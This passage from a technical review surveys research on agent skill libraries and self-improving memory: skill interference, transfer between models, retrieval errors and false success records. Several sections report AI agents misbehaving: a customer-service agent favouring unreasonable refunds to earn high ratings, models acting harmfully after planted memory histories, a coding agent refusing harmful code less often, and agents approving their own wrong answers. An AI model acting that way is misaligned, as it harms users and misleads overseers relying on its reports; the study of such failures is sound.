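Other studies suggest that some skills, but not all, have very different effects on different tasks. *SkillEval* (2026) compared human-written skills that were each reused word for word on several tasks. The benefit of some skills varied substantially from task to task, while the benefit of another varied by only 7.4 points. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* classified 21,948 combinations of task, model and skill by how the skill interacted with the harness. About 86% showed weak or neutral effects, and 6.5% showed interference.

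### The other rules in the library

A skill's ASSAY score is an average over random sets of other skills, with about 40% of the library present. In use, the agent sees nearly all of the library. The score will be a poor guide if the skill behaves differently when more of the library is present.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, found such a case in an agent whose skills tell it what to remember from a text. They measured each skill's contribution by removing it from the full library and asking the agent the same questions again. Removing a skill for saving new facts lowered the score by 0.084, but by only 0.018 if they had already removed a skill for recording how facts relate to each other. Their 314-question tests measure one skill's contribution to within about 0.04, so the difference of 0.066 is only slightly larger than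 the combined uncertainty of the two measurements.

Skills can also interfere with each other. In *SkillFusion* (2026), an agent solved 82.3% of 164 programming tasks with a single skill. Adding instructions that contradicted the skill lowered this to 71.6%, and adding redundant ones lowered it to 75.8%. When contradictions, redundancy and competing preferences were all present, the agent solved 63.1%. This combined loss of 19.2 points was smaller than the 21.9 points obtained by adding the three separately measured losses, so testing skills in pairs would not predict exactly how a whole library performs.

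Adding a second skill does not always hurt an agent's results. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) reports that installing one made coding agents 19.9 percentage points less likely to use the first, but they completed as many tasks as before.

### When a library moves to a new domain

The skill for saving new facts came from an agent that answered questions about long conversations, where its contribution of +0.084 was clearly above zero. Zhao and colleagues then used the same library on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and the skill's contribution was −0.035. They call this "cross-domain utility reversal", but the 95% interval for the HotpotQA figure includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that the skill did harm there.

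They also propose a way to find harmful skills in a new domain without knowing any correct answers. It exploits the fact that these skills write memories, which the agent later searches when it needs to answer a question:

1. The agent reads the new domain's texts and writes memories using all its skills. The method measures how similar each question is to the memories closest to it and averages the results. This average is called the retrieval quality, RQ.
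2. The agent writes its memories again without skill s, and the method computes ψ(s) = RQ(all skills) − RQ(all except s).
3. The method hides the skill with the lowest ψ and repeats the process until no remaining skill scores below a set threshold.

Using only 20 unanswered questions, a method that hides skills improved all six of the libraries that Zhao and colleagues tested on HotpotQA, by 2.1 to 8.6 points. It hid the fact-saving skill in five of them, which is consistent with that skill's effect reversing from helpful to harmful. But it also hid at least one other skill each time, so the gains don't show how much of the harm came from the fact-saving skill.

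For this kind of agent, the measure ranked skills in much the same order as their effect on correct answers did (a correlation of 0.76). It would not help the bookkeeping agent with its date rule, because that rule changes a file and does not affect which memories resemble a question. Another kind of agent would need its own sign of trouble that it can observe without knowing the correct answers.

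### The model that reads the rule

Agents with different models often share skills, and a skill that works well for one model can make another worse. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, took published skills that already helped a strong model and gave them unchanged to weaker ones. The strong models gained 1.3 to 8.5 points. The weaker models did worse with the original skill than with no skill in six of eight settings:

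| Tasks | Weaker model | No skill | Original skill | Adapted skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet editing (200) | GPT-4.1 mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| Questions about US Treasury documents (70) | GPT-4.1 mini | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% |
| Data analysis (150) | GPT-4.1 mini | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% |
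| | GPT-5.4 mini | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% |

Some of these losses are small, such as the two drops of five or six tasks out of 70 on the Treasury questions. The losses of 17 spreadsheet tasks for GPT-5.4 mini and 18 data analysis tasks for Qwen3.5-2B are harder to attribute to chance.

Lan and colleagues explain that the skills leave some steps unstated, such as inspecting a workbook before editing it and checking the result. A strong model takes these steps anyway, but a weak one omits them. This difference explains why a weak model gains less from the skills, but not why it would do worse than with no skill.

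To fix this, they compare the strong and weak models' trajectories on the same training tasks, find the steps that the weak model missed or did badly, and write them into the skill. After up to six rounds, they keep the version that does best on a separate set of tasks. In all eight settings, the adapted skills worked better than no skill. The adapted skills also raised the strong model's score on spreadsheets from 67.5% to at least 76.5%, so the original skill had left out things the strong model needed too.

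Other studies found that skills can move safely from strong models to weak ones. In *SkillOpt* (2026), skills trained on GPT-5.4 improved two smaller models in all four tests, by 3.0 to 9.4 points. In *SkillMentor*, Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026) exchanged skill libraries among eight small models, and every model did better with any of the libraries than with no skills. The libraries contained corrections for mistakes that small models make, and each correction was added only if it improved a model's performance. Weaker models still gained less from a stronger model's library than from their own. Bao and colleagues attribute this to stronger models making fewer of the mistakes that weaker ones need help with.

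Skills that help a weaker model can also harm a stronger one. In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen-3.5-4B develop skills for spreadsheets, which raised its own score from 14.6% to 21.1% but cut Gemini-3.5-Flash's from 50.5% to 18.1%. The skills included an instruction to use single-line Python commands, which kept the small model from making errors but stopped Gemini from writing a complete script. They also required so many separate checks that Gemini could run out of turns before it finished. Yet the small model's skills for mathematics doubled Gemini's score, from 33.0% to 67.5%. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether skills contain general procedures or workarounds for one model's weaknesses. The single-line instruction was meant for a model that struggles with longer commands, but the skills didn't state that condition.

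A model's overall ability is a poor predictor of whether a skill will suit it. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) compared frontier, moderate and weak models using human-written skills on 607 tasks. Every model gained a little on average, and the gains showed no clear pattern by model strength.

### Predicting a skill's value from its text

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often skills written by models do harm. Six models attempted training tasks in five domains, five models turned the trajectories into skills, and the first six then used these skills on held-out tasks. The skill lowered the score in 37 of the 150 combinations of domain, skill-writing model and skill-using model, or 25%. The share was 13% for both spreadsheets and software engineering, but 47% for simulated household tasks.

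The true share could be higher or lower. More than half of the losses were under two points, and some may be noise. Zhang makes the general point that counting gains and losses cannot establish how often skills do harm without repeated runs and an uncertainty interval for each effect. Huang and colleagues averaged three runs per combination.

Reading the skills and discarding the bad ones would take much less work than testing them, but GPT-5.4 could not reliably tell which skills were better. Shown 151 pairs of skills, each pair for the same model and domain, it chose the better one 46.4% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. When the two skills' effects differed by at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so it tended to prefer the worse skill. In one such pair, the better skill named specific ways a spreadsheet can go wrong and what to do about each, while the worse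 one gave general advice.

Huang and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 identify what distinguished the better skills. Three features held up: naming specific causes of failure, giving concrete instructions and listing dangerous actions to avoid. When GPT-5.4 judged the pairs again by these criteria, it was right 73.8% of the time. That figure is probably too high because the criteria were tested on the same collection of pairs they came from. A fairer test gave the criteria to the models that write the skills. The new skills did better than the old ones in all nine comparisons, but by only 1.55 points on average.

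A judge that sees only the skills has to guess which tasks agents will use them for. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) instead scored each skill using both its description and the instructions for the tasks. The researchers split libraries in half by this score and had agents attempt the same tasks with one half or the other, using the same number of skills per task. The agents succeeded more often with the higher-scoring half.

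## How agents choose and follow the wrong skill

An agent usually chooses a skill by its name and description, so it may not see a warning in the body until it has opened the skill. Suppose someone adds the missing condition about date order to the body of the "bank-import" skill. The description still ends with "Use when importing transactions", so the agent will open the skill for Chicago as readily as for Leeds. It can still notice the mismatch if it pays attention to the condition when it reads the body.

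### How a skill reaches the task

Some harnesses search the library for skills whose wording resembles the task. Others list every skill's name and description and let the agent choose. A harness can also put the full text of every skill into the prompt, so the right skill is always included, but the agent has to ignore all the others.

Search by wording can find a skill for the opposite goal, because opposite goals often share most of their words. *STRATA* (2026) describes a case in which an agent had to find a living thing in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, and its memory system retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal. The agent followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, on a task that an agent without memory solved. Search can also miss the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*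 (2026) reports that a direct search of names and descriptions found only 38% to 52% of the skills needed for SkillsBench tasks, depending on how many results it returned.

Quan and Liu (2026), in *EconSkills*, compared several ways of supplying skills on 360 tasks. Each task asks for a figure from an official website, such as the European Central Bank's exchange rate on a certain day. A model turned 50 successful runs into 50 skills, with placeholders for details such as the date and the country. Of the 360 tasks, 150 came from the same families as the skills and differed from each other only in such details. The other 210 had no matching skill. An agent using GPT-5 mini attempted every task once under each condition:

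| Skills in the prompt | Matching skill exists (150 tasks) | No matching skill (210 tasks) | All 360 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 16.7% | 28.1% |
| All 50 | 18.0% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Five found by search | 48.0% | 14.3% | 28.3% |
| Five chosen at random | 41.3% | 12.4% | 24.4% |
| One, marked as optional | 46.0% | 11.4% | 25.8% |

Loading the whole skill library into the prompt cut the success rate by more than half. The prompt contained the right skill for all 150 matching tasks, so a missing skill did not cause the failures on those tasks. Quan and Liu did not separate the effect of a longer prompt from that of conflicting instructions.

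With five skills found by search, the agent solved six more of the matching tasks and five fewer of the others, which left the total almost unchanged. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. The bottom row shows the clearest sign of harm from a near match. On tasks with no matching skill, the agent received the most similar skill, with a note that it could be ignored, and solved 24 tasks instead of 35. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the skill had no effect. In some runs, a roughly relevant skill kept the agent on the wrong page after the agent had stopped making progress.

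The first column also overstates the benefit of the skills, because 50 of its 150 tasks are the ones the skills came from. The agent with one optional skill solved three more of those 50 tasks, but no more of the 100 new ones. Better evidence of transfer came from a separate experiment, in which Quan and Liu supplied the matching skill for each of the 100 new tasks and ran every task three times. Overall success rose from 41.0% to 49.3%, with the success rate rising on 27 tasks and falling on 12. The difficult cases included choosing between a share's closing price and its adjusted closing price, which can be on the same page.

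### Choosing from a growing list

Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, measured what happens when the agent chooses from a longer list. They took SkillsBench tasks on which each of the task's own skills raised the pass rate by at least four percentage points. This gave 38 combinations of task and model, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent first had only the helpful skills, then a library of 52, 102 or 202 skills that included them. The pass rate fell by 8, 14 and 21 percentage points. (The paper writes the last figure as "21%", but the relative loss is over 40%.)

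A longer list could do harm by leading the agent to choose badly or by making it work worse after a good choice. To separate the two, Song and Wei sorted the runs by which skills the agent opened:

| Skills the agent opened | Share of runs, helpful skills only | Pass rate | Share of runs, 202 skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only helpful ones | 88.0% | 52% | 52.6% | 45% |
| At least one other | 0% | – | 8.9% | 9% |
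| None | 12.0% | 12% | 38.5% | 7% |

Multiplying each share by its pass rate and adding the results gives an overall pass rate of 47.2% with only the helpful skills and 27.2% with all 202. Now suppose the agent had the full library but chose as well as it did before:

0.880 × 45% + 0.120 × 7% = 40.4%

Song and Wei attribute the first drop, from 47.2% to 40.4%, to the longer context and the second, from 40.4% to 27.2%, to worse choices, which they call skill shadowing. They estimate the effect of context at 7 points (95% interval −13 to 25) and the effect of shadowing at 14 points (6 to 26). Because the interval for context includes zero, the study doesn't establish whether the longer context did any harm.

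A wrong skill sometimes took the place of the right one, as the word "shadowing" suggests. In a task about counting coins in a Mario video, the agent opened "video-frame-extraction" instead of the helpful skills in all 26 runs. But about three quarters of the runs that left the table's top row moved to the bottom row, where the agent opened no skills. Haiku accounts for most of this shift, since its share of runs without any skill rose from 19% to 66%. Sonnet kept opening skills, and the share of its runs that included a wrong one rose from zero to 14%. The paper's counts of wrong choices conflict. Its list of commonly confused skills covers 109 runs with the full library, but the shares in the table imply only about 44.

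The calculation also assumes that the runs in each row involve equally hard tasks before and after the library grows, which is doubtful. With libraries of 52 and 102 skills, Sonnet passed every run in which it opened no skill, presumably because it skipped the skills on tasks it could already do. For Sonnet alone, the estimated effect at 202 skills was larger for context (11 points) than for shadowing (4 points), but neither was clearly different from zero.

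A larger experiment supports the view that prompt length is not the main problem. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills to 82 SkillsBench tasks. The share of helpful skills that three open-weight models opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they opened none rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. On ten of the tasks, the researchers then replaced the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and file locations with blanks of about the same length, and the share of helpful skills opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%.

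The models could still recognize most of the helpful skills. When Liu and colleagues asked them only to choose from the full list, without doing the task, they picked 73.9% of the helpful ones. Making this a separate first step, and then showing the agent at most five skills, raised the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three tries from 38.6% to 51.6%, the same as with no irrelevant skills. However, the agent can't open a skill that the first step left out, even if it later turns out to need it.

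### Skills that resemble the right one

The 1,000 extra skills in that experiment were a random sample, and agents seldom opened them. Similar skills are harder to reject. *SkillCoach* (2026) compared sets of 50 unneeded skills and found that the skills most similar to the right one did the most damage, followed by skills from the same field and then unrelated skills.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, found the same pattern in search. In libraries of 100 skills, the top result was a correct skill 84.1% of the time when the other skills were random, but only 53.4% of the time when they were similar. Yet when agents did the tasks with the whole library available, expanding it from 5 skills to 100 barely changed their success rate (36.4% to 39.3%), even though the share of opened skills that were correct fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Those agents looked into many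 skills, usually including a correct one, and an agent can open a skill without following it. Song and Wei used only tasks on which the right skill made a difference, so bad choices hurt their agents' performance more.

Some agents open skills they don't need. In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but didn't require its procedure. Six models behaved alike on 44 of them. On the other nine, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened the unneeded skill seven times. Both were among the best at finding and following a skill when they needed it, so a readiness to open skills seems to help when a task requires one and hurt when it doesn't.

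Training can reduce the problem, at least in easy cases. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) trained a model to leave out unneeded skills. With up to 50 irrelevant skills in the list, the model chose an irrelevant one in only 5 of 814 skill calls. But those skills had nothing to do with the tasks, so the test didn't include the near matches that cause the most trouble.

### What changes when the agent follows a skill

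In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong and colleagues examined how skills led to the 125 failures mentioned earlier. They had paired each failed run with a successful one that had the same task, model (Claude Opus 4.6), harness and automatic checker but a different skill or none. They also found 182 pairs in which the agent passed both times but at a much higher cost with one skill, meaning that it used more tokens and more time, and more than twice as much of at least one of them. The failures had these causes:

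| Cause of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent got a required element wrong | 46 |
| It left a required element out | 36 |
| It put the result in the wrong place | 24 |
| It worked in a different software environment from the checker's | 13 |
| It spent its budget on procedure before finishing | 4 |
| The skill did not apply to the task | 2 |

One case shows how a skill can narrow an agent's plan. The task was to write a program that answers questions by searching documents. Users had to be able to set four things: the size of the chunks the program splits documents into, how much the chunks overlap, how many it retrieves, and which language model it uses. An example in the skill covered only the first three. The agent built settings for only those three, so the program failed the check. In the paired run, the agent included a setting for the model. Everything in the example was relevant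 and correct, but the agent treated it as a complete list of what the task required.

In other cases, the difference was in what the agent wrote. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. The agent left out the multiplication by 100, so with exports of 30, imports of 40 and a GDP of 200, it would have entered −0.05 instead of −5.

An agent can also check its work incorrectly. In one task, the agent had to add a file to a project containing an old version of openpyxl, a Python library for spreadsheets. The old version didn't work with the installed Python, so the agent downloaded a modern version, switched to another folder and tested its work there. The checker used the project's own copy, which was still broken. In the paired run, the agent repaired the old copy by changing an import line. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to the skill. Their account includes the commands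 from both runs but no line from the skill that would explain the difference.

Skills can also affect when an agent stops. Excessive checking was the most common cause of higher costs, accounting for 67 of the 182 cases. In these cases, the agent finished the work but kept testing, rebuilding or going through a checklist because the skill presented these steps as mandatory. Long skill texts and reference material accounted for 46 cases, heavy construction procedures for 30, and needless exploration for 17. In the remaining 22, the agent installed or repaired software that the skill had led it to use.

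An agent that follows only part of a skill may do worse than one that has no skill. Han and colleagues scored 779 runs from 0 to 1 by how well the agent kept to the skill's steps and prohibitions, and paired each with a run without skills. Agents that scored below about 0.5 completed less of the task than they did without skills. Han and colleagues attribute this to agents committing to a prescribed tool or format and then not carrying it through. However, a run that goes badly for another reason will also leave steps undone, so the low scores may partly result from poor performance rather than cause it.

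A mismatched procedure doesn't always mislead an agent. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) gave agents such procedures in 32 short runs on web tasks and found none of the signs of interference it had defined in advance. In every run, the current task explicitly gave the agents enough information, so they had little reason to rely on the procedure.

### What the failure cases can establish

Only 2 of the 125 failures came from a skill that did not apply to the task. Dong and colleagues conclude that harmful skills are rarely irrelevant, and more often seem relevant but lead the agent to get details wrong. Their method made this result likely because it gave obviously irrelevant skills little chance to cause a failure. They added public skills only if their names and descriptions closely resembled those of the benchmark's own skills, and the agent could decline to open any of them. The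 cases still show what can go wrong after an agent chooses a plausible skill.

Only 38 of the 125 failures come from pairs in which the agent passed without a skill. In the other 87, it passed with a different skill, so a better skill existed, but the agent might also have failed without one.

Luck can produce the same pattern. If an agent solves a task half the time with or without the skill, it will fail with the skill and succeed without it in one pair of runs in four. Dong and colleagues read the trajectories to exclude unclear cases, which helps, but repeating each run would have been a stronger test.

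The study also does not estimate how often skills do harm. The researchers looked for failures and cost increases among 20,664 possible pairs and kept the ones they could explain. Dividing 125 or 182 by 20,664 would not give a valid rate, because the researchers did not select the cases to be representative.

### Why skills help, and what they cost

Jiang and colleagues studied successes as well as failures. They gave the agent past runs of each task, either as cleaned-up trajectories (which they call workflow memory) or as a skill written from the same runs, and had it attempt the task again. In 528 comparisons, the agent succeeded 59.1% of the time with neither, 55.9% with workflow memory and 61.9% with a skill. The skill's 6.1-point lead over workflow memory is probably real (95% interval 0.8 to 11.4), but its 2.8-point lead over no memory could be due to chance (−2.3 to 8.0).

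That average gain is small, but the effect of a skill varies widely with its source material. Jiang and colleagues tested two agents on three benchmarks. Skills written from five successful runs raised the success rate in all six combinations of agent and benchmark, by 11 to 29 percentage points, while skills written from five failed runs lowered it in all six, by 2 to 11 points.

A language model then compared the trajectories and judged how each skill had affected the run. In 65.7% of cases, it decided that the skill had helped by giving the agent a procedure, such as an order of steps or a list of checks. In 4.5%, it decided that the skill had supplied knowledge the agent lacked.

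In one task, an agent had to speed up an online shop's checkout so that it responded within 800 milliseconds while still fetching a user record, the shop's settings and a user profile from an outside service. The profile request needed the user's ID. Without memory, the agent produced a checkout that responded in 7 milliseconds, and the checker rejected it because it was too fast to have used the service. With workflow memory, the agent fetched the user record and settings together but waited for both before requesting the profile, and the checkout took 915 milliseconds. With a skill that advised starting each request as soon as the information it needs arrives, the agent requested the profile without waiting for the settings, and the checkout took about 710 milliseconds.

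The judge also sorted all the runs into twelve modes, three for successes and nine for failures. This table combines the three kinds of success:

| Outcome | No memory | Workflow memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 59.1% | 55.7% | 61.7% |
| Faulty setup of software or tools | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Wrong output format | 7.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Background service not running properly | 2.7% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
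| Corrupted commands or code | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Wrong algorithm or logic | 8.3% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Work checked without running it | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Out of time | 1.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Skill misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Limit of ability or safety rules | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

With a skill, the agent's combined problems with setup, formats, services and commands fell from 16.5% of runs to 4.4%. But it misapplied or ignored the skill in 10.0% of runs, which offset most of that improvement. Each skill came from earlier attempts at the same task, so this rate could be higher when an agent applies a skill to a new task. Some of the change may only reflect labeling, since the judge could attribute a failure to the skill when it would otherwise have labeled it a wrong format.

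The judge may also have overstated how often skills helped the agent succeed. It labeled 61.6% of the runs with a skill as successes guided by the skill, although the agent succeeded in 59.1% of runs without one. It also gave that label to 10.4% of the runs in which the researchers had supplied no skill.

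## How false records of success spread

The import in Chicago appeared to succeed because the software checked only that each date was valid, but nearly every payment got the wrong date. If the harness stores that run as a success, the library will contain evidence from two companies for a rule that works at only one. In Nakayashiki's experiment with lucky and unlucky runs, the signal was accurate and only the outcome was due to chance. When the signal itself is wrong, more runs add more false records for the agent to use as examples, and the error doesn't average out.

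### Signals that measure the wrong thing

An agent often can't observe whether it achieved what its owner wanted, so it relies on a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies the goal, such as a customer's rating. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly began acting against the interests of users or the company far more often. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then favored refunds because its records linked them to high ratings. The rating accurately reflected the customer's satisfaction, but it didn't measure whether the company should have paid.

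That was one simulation with ten test requests, so it can't show how often a single rating changes an agent's behavior. A broader test used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case, the researchers wrote a history of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the user had a gunshot wound, but Gemini 2.5 Pro only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The seven models acted harmfully in 71.8% of cases on average when the histories were in memory, and in none when they weren't. Telling the models that the memories were "for reference only" reduced the average to 51.4%. The researchers designed the cases to elicit harmful actions, so ordinary histories would probably do less damage.

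A signal of success can also omit something that matters. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent write strategies based on three rounds of ordinary software repairs, then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. Software repairs rarely call for a refusal, so the agent's successes would contain few examples of one. But the researchers did not test other coding advice of the same length, so something other than the strategies' content may have made the agent refuse less often.

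### Errors in the checker

Even an automatic checker with the correct answers can produce false records. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory on web tasks. It based the agents' lessons on the benchmarks' verdicts because a language model's had been too unreliable.

One task asked how much the user had spent at a shop on a certain day. The agent found no orders and correctly answered "$0.00", but the checker compared it with "0" and marked it wrong. The agent then had to explain why it had failed, and it saved a lesson about checking other accounts, alternative email addresses and guest purchases when an order is missing. That advice sounds sensible, and a reader could not tell from it that it came from a bug.

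In another case, the checker was right to mark the task as a success, but the agent still learned a bad lesson. The agent had to check whether a car could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The map website did not show a route, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance, about 21.7 km, and multiplied it by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road. It got about 28 km and answered yes. The checker required only the word "yes", so the agent received full credit and saved the method as a "robust routing fallback". The rough estimate was good enough here because the drive takes about half the one-hour limit, but the method is much less useful when a task asks for the exact travel time.

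The earlier this lesson entered the memory, the more often the agent retrieved it in later map tasks. Whether it entered at all seemed to depend on chance, which may help explain why results on those tasks varied more between runs with ReasoningBank than without memory.

The order of the tasks also mattered. In WebArena's standard order, which starts with mostly easy tasks, ReasoningBank's average success rate was 56.3%, compared with 54.8% without memory. In two random orders, it was 49.8% and 50.7%. Ye and colleagues suspected that the model writing the lessons knew too little about the tasks and the environment. For example, it often recommended programming interfaces, which the agent could not use. When they gave the model the checker's criteria, error messages from the websites and a list of strategies to avoid, success in the random orders rose by 2.9 and 1.1 points, but both results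 were still below the success rate without memory.

### Agents that grade themselves

Outside benchmarks, there is often no answer key, so the agent or another model grades the work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models approved their own wrong answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.4 mini 54%.

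They then tested an agent that answers questions by writing database queries. For each of 1,534 questions, it retrieved the four most similar past attempts with the grades it had given them, wrote a query, graded it and stored it. It approved 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its correct ones. It also made more mistakes when more of the approved attempts it retrieved were wrong. If p is the share of approved attempts that are wrong, the researchers' estimates give an error rate of

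e = 0.32 + 0.38p

and the share of wrong queries among newly approved ones is

0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e))

Suppose the memory starts with no wrong attempts, and each batch of questions draws only on the batch before it:

| Batch | Wrong share of approved memory | Error rate on new questions | Wrong share of newly approved queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 32% | 28% |
| 2 | 28% | 43% | 39% |
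| 3 | 39% | 47% | 43% |
| 4 | 43% | 48% | 44% |
| Final level | 45% | 49% | 45% |

The feedback makes the memory worse, but only up to a point. In the experiment, 42% of the approved attempts were wrong, close to the predicted final level of 45%. Asadolahi and colleagues compare the predicted 45% with the 28% in the first row and conclude that feedback through memory made the problem about 1.6 times as large.

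That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the first row assumes an error rate of 32%, which the agent never achieved. Without memory, it got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If it had approved those answers at the same rates, 43% of the approved ones would have been wrong even with no feedback, so lenient grading alone would account for the observed 42%. The estimated effect of bad memories (the 0.38 in the formula) may also be too high, because questions about the same confusing database will resemble each other and fail for the same reasons. The researchers found the effect at every difficulty level, but this removes only part of the bias.

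The self-graded memory was also slightly better than no memory, with 54.0% of answers correct compared with 52.4%. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when a program marked suspicious attempts as failures. The program looked for signs it could check without knowing the correct answer, such as a query that crashes, returns nothing, or searches for a name that isn't in the question. About 90% of the attempts it marked were wrong.

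Checking the work against other evidence helped much more than asking a stronger model to grade it again. In a collection of Haiku's factual answers, the correlation between the stored grades and correctness was 0.22. Corrections based on GPT-5.4's grades raised it to 0.32. Averaging the grades of three models from that family raised it to 0.27, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. In Chicago, comparing the ledger's monthly totals with the bank's statements would expose the misplaced payments, even if another model approved the import.

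### Invented causes of failure

An agent that is told only that it failed has to guess why, and it may store a wrong guess as a fact. *Honest Lying* calls this "memory confabulation", after some people's tendency to mistake things they imagined for things they observed. The paper examines old logs of GPT-3.5 using Reflexion, which saves the agent's written explanation of each failed attempt. In 16 of the 50 household tasks that needed at least one explanation, at least half of the later explanations were near copies of earlier ones.

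None of the 121 explanations for those 16 tasks mentioned the correct object. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 explanations were about a tomato and a microwave. The harness had shown the agent the correct task before every attempt.

The removal test described earlier, in which the agent solved two of the 16 tasks faster without its memory, gives only weak evidence that the explanations kept it stuck. The paper concludes that the other 14 were too hard for the agent, but some of its results appear to conflict with that. According to the text, the 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve with memory. The detailed results list nine attempts or fewer for 12 of them, including ten that the agent failed to solve in ten attempts without memory. However, the summary of the same results lists none of the 16 as solved with memory.

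If the detailed figures are right, memory helped on more tasks than it harmed. The paper may also have matched some logs to the wrong tasks, because an agent that pursued the wrong object on every attempt seems unlikely to have solved these tasks.

More specific feedback improved the explanations. The researchers used a program to find actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating, and included them in the prompt for the next explanation. The share of explanations that mentioned the right object rose to 86%, but the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks, one more than without memory. GPT-4o mini always mentioned the right object but solved only two tasks, so accurate explanations were not enough to solve most of them.

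### How copying spreads errors

False records do more damage if agents copy them closely. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output too. They call this experience-following. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so the resemblance alone doesn't prove that the agent copied anything.

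The researchers got better evidence by changing the stored outputs of one of the agents, AgentDriver, which plans a car's path using a similar past case as an example. They compared its usual performance with that of a version that retrieved the same cases but saw the correct paths instead of its own. This version soon did better. When the agent stored every plan, or every plan that a language model approved, the gap grew over time as flawed plans became examples for new ones. The gap eventually closed when the agent stored only plans close to the correct path.

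The researchers also compared storage policies on two other agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about health records, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. All three agents used GPT-4o mini, and a comparison with known answers stood in for a careful human reviewer. The table gives their success rates:

| What the agent added to its memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
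|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All three agents did worse when they stored every new record than when they stored none, though the difference was negligible for the third. Storing only the records that a language model approved helped EHRAgent a great deal, but AgentDriver still did worse than with its original records alone.

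Xiong and colleagues then tried deleting records that the agent had rarely retrieved, records that had led to poor results on average, or both. The judge that decided what to store also decided which results were poor:

| Judge and records deleted | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model: none | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Language model: rarely used | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
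| Language model: poor results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Language model: both | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% |
| Strict check: none | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Strict check: rarely used | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Strict check: poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Strict check: both | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |

Deleting rarely used records saved a lot of space and did little harm. With the strict check, it cut EHRAgent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing accuracy. Deleting records with poor results helped all three agents when the judge was accurate, but hurt two of them when the judge was a language model. A lenient judge can approve the mistakes that a false record causes, which makes the record look useful. A good record may also be deleted because the judge misread the results.

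### When an error enters a new rule

An error can also remain after someone deletes the rule that caused it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes propagation, in which an agent retrieves a faulty rule and acts on it, from reproduction, in which a model writes the error into a new rule. Suppose the harness stores the Chicago import as a success. A model later reviews the stored trajectories and writes, "American bank files import correctly after the day and month are swapped." If an engineer then deletes the Leeds rule, this new rule remains. Even if the engineer deletes both, a model could write the new rule again from the Chicago trajectory.

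Wang and colleagues divide this process into three probabilities:

P(a faulty rule is reproduced and stored) = q × α × η

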